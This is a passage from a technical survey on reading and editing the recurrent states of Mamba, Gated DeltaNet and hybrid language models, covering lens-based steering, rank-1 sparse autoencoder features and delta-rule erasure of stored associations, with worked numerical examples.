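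Because the lens averages over texts, it gives no weight to a direction that makes "Paris" more likely in half of them and equally less likely in the other half. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the length of Jv for a direction v is the product of three factors: the average size of its effect, the consistency of that effect over later tokens, and its consistency over texts. Wang and Reid found that Jacobians from different texts in Mamba-2's residual stream had an average cosine similarity of only 0.03 at the first layer and 0.54 at layer 56 of 64. The lens therefore finds directions that have similar effects almost everywhere, and may miss one that matters in the text being edited.

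The state lens recovers a good deal from the state. Wang and Reid tested it on prompts that imply a concept without naming it, and scored from 0 to 1 how reliably the concept ranked near the top. On multi-step factual questions, Mamba-2 scored 0.475 with the residual lens, 0.557 with the state lens and 0.679 with both. In a prompt about the U.S. state where the Space Needle is, the state lens at one layer ranked "Seattle" first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt, while the residual lens lost the word for part of that stretch. But in a question about the emerald's birth month, "May" never entered the state lens's top 100, even though Mamba-2 gave the correct month number, so a concept that the lens cannot find may still be present in some other form.

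### Three edits

Let x be the state written as one vector, and let a and b be the directions for the source word and the target word, each scaled to length one. Wang and Reid compared three edits:

- **Signed transfer**, x + (x·a)(b − a), removes the source component and adds an equal amount of the target.
- **Sign-guarded steering**, x + |x·a|(b − a), does the same but ignores the sign of the source component.
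- **Coordinate exchange** expresses x in terms of a and b plus a remainder, swaps the two coefficients and keeps the remainder.

When a and b have length one, the exchange is a reflection. With d = b − a, it gives x − 2d(d·x)/(d·d).

The edits differ most when the source component, x·a, is negative. This can happen even if the model is about to output the source word, because x·a also includes everything else in the state that overlaps with a. For example, if a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and x = (−2, 1), subtracting the source component from the target component gives 1 − (−2) = 3.

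| Edit | Result | Target minus source |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−2, 1) | 3 |
| Signed transfer | (0, −1) | −1 |
| Sign-guarded steering | (−4, 3) | 7 |
| Coordinate exchange | (1, −2) | −3 |

Only the guarded edit is certain not to move the state away from the target. It raises the difference between the target and source components (target minus source) by 2|x·a|(1 − a·b), which is never negative. Exchange changes this difference by −2d·x, so it moves the state towards the target only if the source component is the larger of the two. Neither edit is guaranteed to shift the model's output towards the target, because later layers can respond in other ways.

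Wang and Reid applied each edit at every token of the prompt, in the middle half of the layers. Each edit carries over in the state to the next token, where the next edit acts on it. In the example, a second exchange returns the state to (−2, 1), a second signed transfer leaves it at (0, −1), and a second application of guarded steering pushes it further, to (−8, 7). When the state changes slowly, successive exchanges may therefore largely cancel, while guarded edits can accumulate into larger changes. Wang and Reid note this accumulation but do not test whether cancellation weakens exchange.

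### Making the target word appear

The first test gives the model a few examples, then asks it to name a member of a category. In one trial, Mamba-1 would answer "Canada" without the edit, and "Brazil" ranks 20th among its possible next tokens. The edit replaces Canada with Brazil, and the trial succeeds if "Brazil" enters the top five. In every trial, the target word ranked outside the top ten before the edit.

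The table shows the number of successes when Wang and Reid edited both the residual stream and the state, and when they edited only the state. The last column shows the results of three runs that used random directions, matched in size to the state-only guarded edits.

| Model | Trials | Exchange, both | Guarded, both | Exchange, state | Guarded, state | Random, state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
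| Mamba-1 | 446 | 85 | 426 | 31 | 290 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Mamba-2 | 335 | 114 | 333 | 1 | 258 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Mamba-3 | 728 | 207 | 677 | 7 | 662 | 3, 5, 10 |
| Nemotron-3.5 | 621 | 130 | 621 | 0 | 489 | 17, 11, 3 |

Guarded steering of the state alone succeeded in 65% to 91% of trials. It ranked the target first in 45% (Mamba-1) to 81% (Mamba-3) of trials. The random controls show that a disturbance of the same size is not enough on its own. On Mamba-2, reversing the direction of the guarded edit never succeeded and lowered the target's rank in all 335 trials.

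The sign of the source component also matters. Signed transfer and guarded steering are identical when that component is positive, but signed transfer never succeeded on Mamba-2's state. In the residual stream, the guard is less useful and can do harm. On Pythia, signed transfer succeeded in all 399 trials and guarded steering in 298.

Much of the guarded edit's success depends on its size. Wang and Reid repeated the Mamba-2 state test with each edit fixed at a small relative size typical of signed transfer. The target's rank still improved in 332 of the 335 trials, but the target reached the top five in only 49, compared with 258 in the original test. They did not match the sizes of guarded edits and exchanges, so the table does not show which is more effective for a given amount of change.

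A strong edit can also overshoot. In the Canada trial, guarded steering raised "Brazil" to rank 1 when applied to the residual stream and to rank 2 when applied to the state. With both edits at once, "Brazil" fell to rank 11,560 and the model produced the fragment "b".

### Using the new concept in an answer

A correction is of little use if the model can only repeat the new word, so Wang and Reid's harder test uses 90 questions in which the edited concept is a step towards the answer. For example, if a question asks for Einstein's first name and the edit replaces Einstein with Newton, the model should answer "Isaac".

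| Model | Correct before editing | Exchange, both | Guarded, both | Guarded, state | Named the new concept instead (guarded, both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 20 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 55 |
| Mamba-2 | 25 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 37 |
| Mamba-3 | 27 | 6 | 0 | 16 | 74 |
| Nemotron-3.5 | 49 | 15 | 1 | 5 | 73 |

Exchange produced the requested answer in 6 to 15 trials on these models and in 5 on Pythia. Exchange on the state alone produced it once on each Mamba model and never on Nemotron, which was no more often than the unedited models did. When exchange failed, the model usually began its answer with the same token as it had before the edit.

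Guarded steering failed differently. All four models answered the Einstein question with "Newton". The edit appears to have made the word so prominent that the models output it instead of using the concept to answer, though Wang and Reid do not isolate the cause. The edit could also have conflicted with the prompt or damaged what the state holds about the question.

The best evidence that a state edit can change a reasoning step comes from Mamba-3. Guarded steering of its state alone produced the requested answer to 16 of the 90 questions, 15 of them new, while each random control produced one. When the edit replaced an elephant with a snake in a question about the animal's nose, the model answered "tongue". Adding the residual edit changed this answer to "snake". It removed all 16 successes, and 11 of them became the name of the new concept. The guarded residual edit alone also produced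 no requested answers and named the new concept 63 times, so it probably overrode the state edit by pushing the model towards that word.

The best edit also depends on the model and the lens. Signed transfer with the readout-only lens, applied to the state alone, reached 19 of 90 on Mamba-3 and 7 of 90 on Mamba-1. On Mamba-1, the guarded state edits in the table covered only 12 of the 33 layers in the middle range. On Nemotron, signed transfer reached 31 of 90, but the state edit added nothing to the effect of editing the residual stream. Nemotron's attention cache, which Wang and Reid did not edit directly, may have supplied the original concept.

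These scores are low partly because of the models themselves. The Mamba models answered fewer than a third of the original questions correctly, so they may often be unable to answer the substituted question either. Gurnee and colleagues used exchange in the residual stream on a similar set of questions and got the requested answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) reports 47 of 90 on Qwen3.6-27B with signed transfer. Pythia, a transformer, did about as badly as the Mamba models, which suggests that size and training matter at least as much as recurrence. No one has yet tried these state edits on a large recurrent model that answers such questions reliably.

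### Naming an injected concept

Wang and Reid also added a word's direction to the state without removing another. They told the model in the prompt that a researcher might have injected a thought, and asked what the thought was about. They supplied the start of the reply, stating that the model detected a thought about a word, and the model had to produce the word. They injected the direction throughout the question, at eight times the average size of the existing activation.

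Nemotron output the injected word in 93 of 99 trials and Mamba-3 in 49 of 101, but Mamba-2 in only 4 of 99 and Mamba-1 in none of 99. In one Nemotron trial, "lightning" rose from rank 25,338 to first. Injection into the residual stream succeeded in 6 trials on Mamba-3 and in none on the other three models.

The test shows that something added to the state can persist until a later token and affect the output. It does not show that a model can detect an edit on its own, because the supplied reply already includes the claim that there is a thought. At eight times the normal size, the injected direction probably overwhelms much of what the state held before, and the test does not check whether the model retains the rest.

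Success on this test does not predict success on the others. Mamba-1 never named an injected word, yet guarded steering of its state brought the target into the top five in 65% of trials. Wang and Reid's earlier paper found a similar difference in Huginn, a transformer that applies the same four layers repeatedly. Edits redirected Huginn's reports about content it had computed itself 98% of the time, but it named none of 97 injected concepts.

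### Reading, producing and reasoning

To test whether a model uses a concept when it works something out, we have to replace the concept in the state and see whether the answer to a question that depends on it changes. Reading a word from the state shows only that a decoder can recover it, and steering the model to say the word shows only that the direction leads to the output. Even if the answer changes, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that a direction that reliably shifts behaviour may combine several concepts or exploit a shortcut, and need not be a variable in the model's ordinary computation.

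In Mamba-2, the state lens beat the residual lens on all six types of reading task, and guarded steering of the state made the target word appear in 77% of trials, but the same method redirected only two of 90 answers. Wang and Reid also removed up to ten of the strongest word directions from the state at every token, in all 33 layers of the middle range. All 37 answers that had been correct stayed correct. The model must have relied on the residual stream, on other parts of the state, or on information it wrote back to the state after each removal.

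A readable concept can also affect some tasks and not others. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced the concept "Spanish" with "French" in the residual stream. The model then said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to do so. "Spanish" was readable with the lens in every case, but the edit affected only the tasks that required the model to name the language or reason from it. Checking a correction by asking the model directly could therefore miss places where the old information still has an effect.

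Recurrent states can still matter for reasoning despite these weak results. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) describes a hybrid model that looks up entries in a dictionary given in its prompt. Copying the recurrent states of three particular layers from a run with a different question made the model retrieve that question's entry 99% of the time. Copying the states of other groups of layers had no effect. Those three layers therefore carry the information that selects the entry. A copied state includes this information in whatever form the model uses, while an edit built from one word's average direction may include only part of it.

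Better directions could close some of the gap. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) represented each concept in vision-language models by a set of tokens instead of just its name, and larger sets generally redirected multi-step answers more strongly. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) found that detectors trained on a concept pick up directions that have little effect on the output, and that removing those directions substantially improved steering. Neither paper tested its method on a recurrent state.

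Even replacing the whole hidden state at a layer does not always change the model's final answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) interrupted Qwen3.5-4B's written reasoning just before it mentioned a candidate answer, and replaced the whole hidden state at one layer with the state from another point in the same reasoning. This made the model mention a different candidate 70% of the time, but changed the final answer in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the intervention. The rest of the written reasoning was still available to the model.

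Word directions are also poorly suited to correcting a single fact, because the lens averages p_t q_tᵀ over thousands of tokens with different queries, so the direction for "Canada" is not tied to any one key. If a conversation says that Anna lives in Canada and Ben was born there, replacing Canada with Brazil affects both facts. Exchange preserves the part of the state orthogonal to the two word directions, but other facts can overlap with those directions and are therefore not protected. Wang and Reid scored only the requested output, so their results do not show how much of the remaining memory was preserved.

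## Adding or removing a single token's write

Recurrent layers update their state in smaller units than the word directions of the previous section. In Gated DeltaNet, each token adds one matrix, β_t v_t k_tᵀ, to each head's state, and an editor can remove or replace that matrix. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) does this with matrices learned from the model's own states.

### Learning matrices shaped like writes

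The matrices come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that breaks a model's internal vectors into reusable parts. In the standard form, which *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out, an SAE converts a vector x into a much longer vector f and then rebuilds x from it:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here σ is a function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and few active entries in f. Each entry of f controls one column of W_dec, called a feature. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable in the text, such as a proper noun.

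SAEs are usually trained on the residual stream. For example, Decode Research's *qwen3.5-27b* page lists a set of SAEs from Qwen with 81,920 features for each layer's residual stream. Each feature is a vector, so it cannot replace a matrix in the recurrent state.

An ordinary SAE can learn from a flattened state. For a 128-by-128 state, each feature then has 16,384 numbers and can mix many different writes. Young instead requires every feature to be the outer product of a learned value v̂_i and a learned key k̂_i, which takes only 256 numbers. The result has rank 1, like the matrix that one token adds. The SAE approximates the state, after subtracting the average state M, as

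S_t − M ≈ Σ_i a_i v̂_i k̂_iᵀ

where only the 32 largest coefficients a_i are non-zero. The restriction costs little accuracy in layers 1 and 9 of Qwen3.5-0.8B, where the error is at most about 8% higher than with unrestricted features, but in layer 17 it is 75% higher.

Young trained a separate SAE for each head on states from 5,000 web passages. The main one, for head 4 of layer 9, has 2,048 features, of which only 316 were active on the validation text. One feature was active on punctuation next to list numbers, and another on fragments of newly introduced names.

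These features describe the whole state and not the latest write. A large coefficient can reflect something an earlier token stored, so researchers have to test whether a feature can stand in for the current write.

### The replacement test

At a token where at least one feature is active, the test proceeds as follows:

1. Let the model process the token, then subtract its write β_t v_t k_tᵀ from one head's state.
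2. Insert a_i v̂_i k̂_iᵀ for the feature with the largest coefficient.
3. Continue the forward pass and compare the model's next-token probabilities with the original ones, using the KL divergence.
4. Repeat from the same saved state with nothing inserted, and again with a random rank-1 matrix that has the same coefficient.

The table gives the median divergence, where lower is better. The Qwen3.5-0.8B results are all for head 4.

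| Model and layer | Positions | Learned write | Deletion | Random write | Learned write beats deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 1 | 1,500 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 9 | 1,851 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 17 | 1,500 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |
| Mamba-2-370M, layer 24 | 2,500 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 2.32 | 88.1% |

The learned write beat deletion at 92.4% of all 4,851 positions in Qwen. The choice of head does not explain this, because the rate averaged 89.3% over the 15 usable heads of layer 9. The random write did worse than deletion, so the direction of the inserted matrix matters.

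However, outperforming deletion is only weak evidence that a learned write works well. The learned write lowered the median divergence by 63% in layer 9 but by less than 30% in the other two layers. In a test of 87 features, the typical learned write still changed the most probable next token at about 40% of positions, compared with 63% to 70% for deletion.

Deletion is also an unusually harmful baseline under the delta rule. Young subtracts the value that the token added but does not restore what the token erased under the same key. In the first section's example, the state returned (1.8, 0.6) for the key k₂ before the second write and (1, 2) after it. Subtracting only v₂k₂ᵀ would make it return (0, 0), losing both the old value and the new one. To undo the whole correction, an editor would have to subtract β_t(v_t − α_t S_{t-1}k_t)k_tᵀ. Mamba-2 does not erase by key, so deletion does less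 unintended damage there, and the 88.1% result is less affected by this problem.

The size of the effects is also uncertain, because the paper reports both a pooled median divergence of 0.40 and medians of 0.0004 to 0.0007 for individual features, which cannot describe the same measurements. In another test on 20 passages, deleting the writes at every position where features of one large group were active raised the prediction loss by only 0.005 bits per token.

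#### Does the learned write resemble the one it replaces?

Of the 316 active features, 222 had some similarity to the model's own write, with a median cosine of 0.26. The other 94 had almost none, with a median of about 0.01. The two groups passed the test about equally often, at 91.4% and 89.0%. If the test measured how well a feature reproduces the missing association, the second group should have done much worse.

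One possible explanation is that the inserted matrix adds more of what the state already holds. Because the layer normalises each head's output, the addition can turn the output back towards its original direction without restoring the association. Young also took the largest rank-1 part of an ordinary SAE's reconstruction of the state, scaled it to the size of the model's write and inserted it. On layer 9 this beat deletion 91.4% of the time, against 91.3% for the learned write, which is consistent with the explanation. Inserting the largest rank-1 part of the actual state would test it directly, but the paper does not report this test.

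The size of the inserted write also matters. One feature with a cosine of about 0.01 did better than deletion at more than 93% of its positions when inserted at its natural, small size. When scaled up to the size of the model's own write, it caused 13 times as much divergence as deletion.

### Predicting the change in a token's score

A write in the right direction should make a chosen token more likely. To find that direction, Young derives how a small rank-1 change affects the token's logit, which is its score before the model converts scores into probabilities.

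Suppose an editor adds ε v̂ k̂ᵀ to a head's state after token t₀. By the law in the first section, the change at token t is

δ_t = ε v̂ (k̂ᵀA_{t₀+1}…A_t),  A_s = α_s(I − β_s k_s k_sᵀ)

If k̂ is nearly at right angles to all the keys in between, the delta-rule factors hardly affect it and only the decay remains:

δ_t ≈ ε G v̂ k̂ᵀ,  G = α_{t₀+1}…α_t

The query q_t then reads out ε G (k̂ᵀq_t) v̂. The layer's output projection, W_O, maps this into the residual stream. As in the previous section, let u_w be the vector that converts the final residual stream into a score for token w. The predicted change in the logit is

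Δℓ_w ≈ ε · G · (k̂ᵀq_t) · (u_wᵀW_O v̂)

The three factors after ε are the fraction of the write that survives decay, the match between the written key and the later query, and the match between the projected value and the token being scored. For example, suppose ε = 2 and ten tokens lie in between, each with a decay of 0.99, so G = 0.904. If the key-query match is 0.5 and the value-token match is 0.3, the logit rises by 0.27. This raises the token's odds by 31% against any token whose logit stays the same.

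The paper's notation is inconsistent about which vector is the key. It defines the state with keys in rows, so a write is k vᵀ, and v_i would be the key in a learned matrix v_i w_iᵀ. But the formula multiplies w_i by the query and v_i by the token's vector, which makes w_i the key and v_i the value. The version above names each vector by its role. It also includes W_O, which the paper's main formula omits, because a head's value and a token's vector have different lengths and W_O maps between them.

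Several steps are approximations. A later key that overlaps with k̂ changes the result considerably. If one later token has β = 0.5 and a key whose dot product with k̂ is 0.6, a query equal to k̂ retrieves 0.82 of the value instead of all of it, and a query equal to the later key retrieves 0.3 of it instead of 0.6. The formula also leaves out the normalisation and output gate that Yang and colleagues place before the output projection, and how the layers above process the changed output.

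#### Why the formula fits features better than edits

For 50 learned features, each tested at four sizes on 500 prompts, the formula's predictions accounted for a median of 98% of the variation in the measured changes (median R² = 0.98).

This number overstates how well the formula predicts. The main text describes the formula as having no fitted parameters, but in the appendix G is fitted by least squares, with a separate value for each combination of prompt, feature and token. The fitted G absorbs the effects of normalisation and the higher layers, which someone editing the state would not know in advance. The result also holds only for the tokens the model ranked highest. For the token ranked 50th, R² fell to about 0.05.

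The formula's predictions were far less accurate when Young used it to choose edits. For a target token w, the best value of length one is W_Oᵀu_w divided by its length, since this maximises the last factor. The paper does not specify which key goes with it. In 2,000 trials that each wrote such a value at a single position, the target's logit moved in the predicted direction 84.6% of the time. But the correlation between the predicted and measured changes was only 0.16, so the predictions accounted for less than 3% of the variation in the measured changes.

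### Erasing one write and adding others

For the erasure test, Young chose one feature in layer 9 and deleted the model's write at 150 positions where that feature was active. The log-probability of the feature's preferred token fell by a median of 0.116 nats (95% confidence interval 0.042 to 0.265), an 11% drop in probability.

The practical effect was tiny. The preferred token had a median rank of 68,485 before the edit and 77,444 after it, so the model would not have output it even without the edit. Young also selected this token because its log-probability fell the most in total when the feature's writes were deleted. If the selection used the same positions as the test, some drop was guaranteed. Young concludes that erasure affects only the token that the feature promotes, but gives no measurements for other tokens, which an editor would need to judge the damage.

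Adding the feature's learned write at 150 positions where the feature was inactive had no significant effect, even at four times its natural size.

Larger writes can change what the model generates. Young wrote the value for a target token at three consecutive positions and had Qwen3.5-0.8B generate 20 tokens with greedy decoding. A trial succeeded if the target appeared anywhere in those tokens. A quarter of the targets initially ranked between 100 and 1,000. The rest were common, rare or topical words that did not fit the context, and Young puts their initial ranks at about 10,000 or lower.

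| Size of each write, relative to the model's own | Mid-ranked targets | All targets |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 33.3% | 8.3% |
| 1.5 times | 66.7% | 16.7% |
| 3 times | 100% | 25.0% |
| 6 times | 66.7% | 16.7% |

Many of the out-of-context targets rose by thousands of places, but none reached first place at any write size. Every success in the last column therefore comes from the mid-ranked group. The 66.7% for the largest writes follows from this and the overall rate.

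The edit worked less well at six times the normal size, probably because it overwhelmed the rest of the context. Young does not measure how the edits affected text quality or compare the edits with random writes of the same size.

The success rates for mid-ranked targets are also all exact thirds of 300 trials. The trials combine 30 prompts and five positions with only a few target words, so many of the trials probably share an outcome. The 100% may therefore come from few independent cases.

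In 2024, Paulo and colleagues steered the states of Mamba and RWKV-v5 by adding average differences. Young's newer method works at a finer scale, changing individual writes in a single head. Young presents it as the first method, to the author's knowledge, to steer the recurrent cache in a state-space or hybrid layer, but the 2024 work preceded it.

An edit at that scale is precise in one sense but poorly suited to changing a fact, because a sentence contains many tokens and, in Qwen3.5-4B, each token writes to the states of 768 heads. None of these experiments changes the writes for a fact stated in the prompt and then tests the model on that fact and others.

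### Fewer newlines from a larger model

Young also tried to change the layout of text from Qwen3.5-4B-Base, using features trained on the 0.8-billion-parameter model. The layer has 16 heads in the smaller model and 32 in the larger one, and Young does not explain how the features were matched to the additional heads.

For each head in layer 9, Young selected the ten features that were most active at sentence boundaries compared with other tokens. Increasing their coefficients during generation changed the number of newlines in 400 tokens, averaged over 40 prompts:

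- from 16.8 without the edit to 12.7 when the increase was twice the features' average activation at boundaries;
- to 11.2 at five times that activation;
- to 13.4 at ten times.

Increasing random features by the largest size gave 19.0 newlines, so the reduction depended on which features were increased. The result at five times remained significant after correcting for the four sizes tested.

Surprisingly, strengthening features that are active where sentences end produced fewer breaks. When a feature is active therefore does not reliably predict what adding it will do, so an editor has to measure each feature's effect on the output.

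The same approach failed for proper nouns in one head of layer 12. Amplifying the ten features most active on proper nouns left the rate of capitalised words almost unchanged, at 8.5% compared with 8.6%. No feature in that head distinguished proper nouns well.

### Where the method fails

The result of the replacement test did not hold for one head of layer 12 in Qwen3.5-4B, where the learned write did better than deletion at only 48% of 600 positions. The SAE for this head reconstructed the state more accurately than the one for the smaller model, so insufficient training is probably not the cause. Young concludes that an SAE can reconstruct states accurately without its features matching individual writes, and suggests training directly for that match.

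In one DeltaNet head, the few features that resembled the model's writes had a median cosine of 0.997, far higher than in Qwen, yet the learned writes beat deletion at only 48.3% of positions. DeltaNet has no decay, so its state accumulates everything it has read, and a single rank-1 matrix accounted for 98% of the state's variance. Young argues that the features therefore learned the average direction of all past writes instead of what the current token added. In RWKV-7, learned writes beat deletion at 45.3% of positions, although the paper's conclusion groups it with Mamba-2 as a model where they did better than deletion.

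On Mamba-2, replacement worked, but the logit formula had an R² of −0.07, worse than always predicting the average change. The generation edit did not increase the target's appearance in any overall measure across 3,600 trials. Young attributes the formula's failure to a different kind of gate. But Mamba-2 multiplies the whole state by one number, so reducing the transitions to G is exact there, while it is only approximate in Gated DeltaNet. The error must enter elsewhere, perhaps between the head's output and the logits.

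Mamba-2's write is an outer product too, as the first section's table shows, but Young also treats it as diagonal and uses this to explain why Mamba-2's learned features resemble its writes less closely. The rank of the write therefore cannot explain the difference. Wang and Reid steered Mamba-2's state successfully, so the failed edit does not mean that the state resists steering.

Finally, the features depend on the random seed used to train the SAE. Different seeds produced similar numbers of features in each group, but fewer than 1% of individual features had a close match (a cosine above 0.9) in another run. An editor who retrains the SAE cannot reuse an edit by the old feature's number, and would have to find a suitable feature again and retest its effects.

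## Overwriting or erasing one association with the delta rule

Young deleted a token's write by subtracting what that token had added, regardless of what the state returned for that token's key at the time of the edit. The delta rule instead computes its change from what the state currently returns for a key. A recurrent layer applies the rule at every token, using a key and value it computes itself, but an editor can apply the same formula between two tokens with any key and value.

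### The smallest change that sets one reading

Suppose k is a key of length one. The state returns Sk for it, and an editor wants it to return v*. The edit is

S′ = S + (v* − Sk)kᵀ

Since kᵀk = 1, the new reading S′k is Sk + (v* − Sk) = v*. Setting v* = 0 gives S′ = S − (Sk)kᵀ, which erases the value the state returned for k. If k does not have unit length, the editor divides the added term by kᵀk.

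Many other changes D would also make the state return v*. Each of them splits into a part along k and a part that only affects directions at right angles to k:

D = (Dk)kᵀ + D(I − kkᵀ)

To make the state S return v* for the key k, an edit D must satisfy Dk = v* − Sk, so every successful edit has the same component along k. Any component orthogonal to k makes the edit larger without changing the value read for k. The delta-rule edit has no such component, so it is the smallest successful edit, measured by the sum of its squared entries.

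Even the smallest change can damage other associations. As with the model's own writes, the reading for any query q changes by c(v* − Sk), where c = kᵀq is the overlap between q and k, which is zero when they are at right angles. The damage also grows with the difference between the old and new readings for k, so replacing a value with a similar one does less harm than erasing it.

### Erased, protected and never stored

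In this example, values have one coordinate, so the state is a single row and each reading is a single number. The keys are k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8), whose dot product is 0.6.

Writing 5 under k₁ into an empty state gives (5, 0). This state returns 3 for k₂, so to write 10 under k₂, the delta rule adds only the remaining 7, as 7k₂ᵀ. The new state, (9.2, 5.6), returns 10 for k₂, but the write also raised the value returned for k₁ by 0.6 × 7 = 4.2, from 5 to 9.2.

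Erasing k₁ leaves the state at (0, 5.6). The reading for k₁ drops to 0, but the reading for k₂ also falls, from 10 to 4.48, a loss of 0.6 × 9.2 = 5.52. The edit removed the entire 9.2 reading for k₁, although 4.2 of it came from the write under k₂.

To keep the reading for k₂, the editor can restrict the change to the direction at right angles to k₂:

p = k₁ − 0.6k₂ = (0.64, −0.48)

Adding a multiple of p changes the reading for k₁ by 0.64 times that multiple and does not change the reading for k₂. Lowering the reading for k₁ by 9.2 therefore means adding −14.375p = (−9.2, 6.9). The resulting state, (0, 12.5), returns 0 for k₁ and still returns 10 for k₂.

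If the 5 had never been written, the state would be 10k₂ᵀ = (6, 8). It would still return 6 for k₁, even though nothing was stored under that key, because k₁ overlaps k₂.

| State | Values | Reading for k₁ | Reading for k₂ | Distance from never-stored state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | (9.2, 5.6) | 9.2 | 10 | 4.0 |
| k₁ erased | (0, 5.6) | 0 | 4.48 | 6.5 |
| k₁ erased, k₂ protected | (0, 12.5) | 0 | 10 | 7.5 |
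| 5 never stored | (6, 8) | 6 | 10 | 0 |

Both erasures move the state further from the never-stored state because they target a reading of 0 for k₁, when it should be 6. A protected edit with v* = 6 would give exactly (6, 8), but the editor would have to know that number, which depends on what the rest of the text alone would have stored. Erasing k₁ before the write under k₂ would also have worked, because the 10 would then have been written to an empty state.

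The best result depends on the purpose. A reading of zero may be enough to stop a model from using a wrong number, but it does not hide that the record existed, because a zero where the overlap predicts 6 is a sign of an edit.

Overwriting has the same three outcomes. Replacing the reading for k₁ with 7 changes the state to (7, 5.6) and lowers the reading for k₂ from 10 to 8.68. The protected version changes the state to (7, 7.25) and keeps the reading for k₂ at 10. If the text had contained 7 instead of 5 from the start, the state would be (10.48, 4.64) and the reading for k₁ would be 10.48.

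### Why protection runs out

To protect several keys, let them be the columns of a matrix R, with no key a combination of the others. The part of k at right angles to all of them is

p = k − R(RᵀR)⁻¹Rᵀk

and the protected edit is

S′ = S + (v* − Sk)pᵀ/‖p‖²

The protected edit is 1/‖p‖ times as large as the unprotected edit. In the example, ‖p‖ is 0.8, so the change has size 11.5 instead of 9.2.

Now suppose the editor also wants to keep the reading of 5.6 for k₃ = (0, 1). The keys k₂ and k₃ span the whole plane, so p is zero and the formula fails. No other formula would help, because k₁ = (k₂ − 0.8k₃)/0.6, so the reading for k₁ must be (10 − 0.8 × 5.6)/0.6 = 9.2 as long as the other two readings stay the same.

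In a head with 128 key coordinates, 128 independent retained keys fix every possible reading in this way. Protecting fewer keys still makes the edit larger. If the retained keys point in random directions, the average of ‖p‖² is 1 − n/128 for n keys. The protected edit is then about 1.4 times as large as the unprotected one with 64 retained keys, 4 times with 120 and 11 times with 127. Processing a text of a few thousand tokens involves writing under far more than 128 keys in every head.

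Protection also covers only the exact keys on the list. The query (0.71, 0.71), about 8 degrees from k₂, returns 10.5 before the protected erasure of k₁ and 8.8 after it. Later text will rarely produce a query exactly equal to a stored key, so some loss is likely even for protected facts.

The alternative is to let every reading change a little. *GROM* (2026) describes an edit to a model's weights that balances forgetting some inputs against preserving the response to others, with a penalty on the size of the edit. Applied to a recurrent state, with r = v* − Sk, the same trade-off means choosing D to minimise

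w_f‖Dk − r‖² + w_r‖DR‖² + μ‖D‖²

where w_f is the weight on forgetting, w_r the weight on retention and μ the penalty on size. The solution is

D = w_f r kᵀ(w_f kkᵀ + w_r RRᵀ + μI)⁻¹

With equal weights and a negligible penalty, erasing k₁ in the three-key example lowers its reading from 9.2 to 1.66, but also lowers the reading for k₂ from 10 to 7.24 and raises the one for k₃ from 5.6 to 7.81. Changing the weights can shift the damage among the readings but cannot eliminate it.

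### From two keys to a pretrained model

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test that applies this erasure from outside to a pretrained language model and then checks both the erased fact and the others. Young came closest by deleting the writes in a single head where one learned feature was active, which barely affected the output. Ramesh compared eleven conditions on Kimi Linear, including instructions to forget, masked attention entries and subtraction of a saved state difference, but none sets the reading for a chosen key. How well the edit works in practice is therefore unknown, and several features of real models make it harder than the example suggests.

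#### Finding the key

In the example, the editor knows the key. In a real layer, the key comes from the residual stream and a short convolution over neighbouring tokens, so the same word gets different keys in different sentences. The convolution is very important for recall, and *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) cites experiments that trace Mamba's ability to continue a repeated pattern to it. In "Anna lives in Canada", the layer may store "Canada" under a key that mostly reflects the words before it.

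An editor can record the keys while the model reads that sentence, but a later question produces its own query. Gupta, Das and Gupta (2026), in *The Query Knows What to Forget*, work out what a key-based edit misses. They split the query into a part along the key and a part at right angles to it:

q = ρk + q⊥, with ρ = kᵀq

Erasing k removes ρSk from the reading and leaves Sq⊥. In the example, erasing k₁ lowers the reading for the query (0.8, 0.6) from 10.72 to 3.36.

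Erasing along the expected query instead of the recorded key would remove more of what the question retrieves. But different wordings of the question produce different queries, so covering them requires erasing more directions, and each additional direction also removes more of the other stored facts.

#### A fact in many places

Qwen3.5-4B has 768 recurrent heads, so a six-token sentence produces 4,608 writes. Many probably have little to do with the fact, but the editor does not know in advance which ones matter.

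In a very small model, it can be easy to find where an association is stored. *Constant-Memory Recall* (2026) reports tests of a model with two memory blocks that had to recall one of 32 possible values. Zeroing the first block's state after the model had read the pairs lowered accuracy to 3.4% or less in all three training runs, while zeroing the second block's state left accuracy above 99%.

Even there, linear probes trained on 24,576 examples did not recover the target value's vector with a cosine similarity above 0.9 from any of the tested readings of the state. An editor may therefore be able to tell which state matters but not check what it holds. To overwrite an association, the editor also needs a suitable v* for every head. The editor could run the model on the corrected sentence from the same starting point and record the values it computes, but those values may also depend on the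 context.

#### Partial writes and normalised outputs

When the text itself contains a correction, the layer applies the delta rule with a write strength β below one. After p rewrites under exactly the same key and n further tokens of decay, the remaining share of the old association is

((1 − β)α)^p αⁿ

where α is a constant decay factor. *Attention as Conditioning* (2025) gives 5.8% for DeltaNet after eight rewrites, which corresponds to β = 0.3 and no decay. With a decay of about 0.98, the share is 4.9%, and 50 more tokens reduce it to 1.8%. A purely additive memory keeps the whole of the old association.

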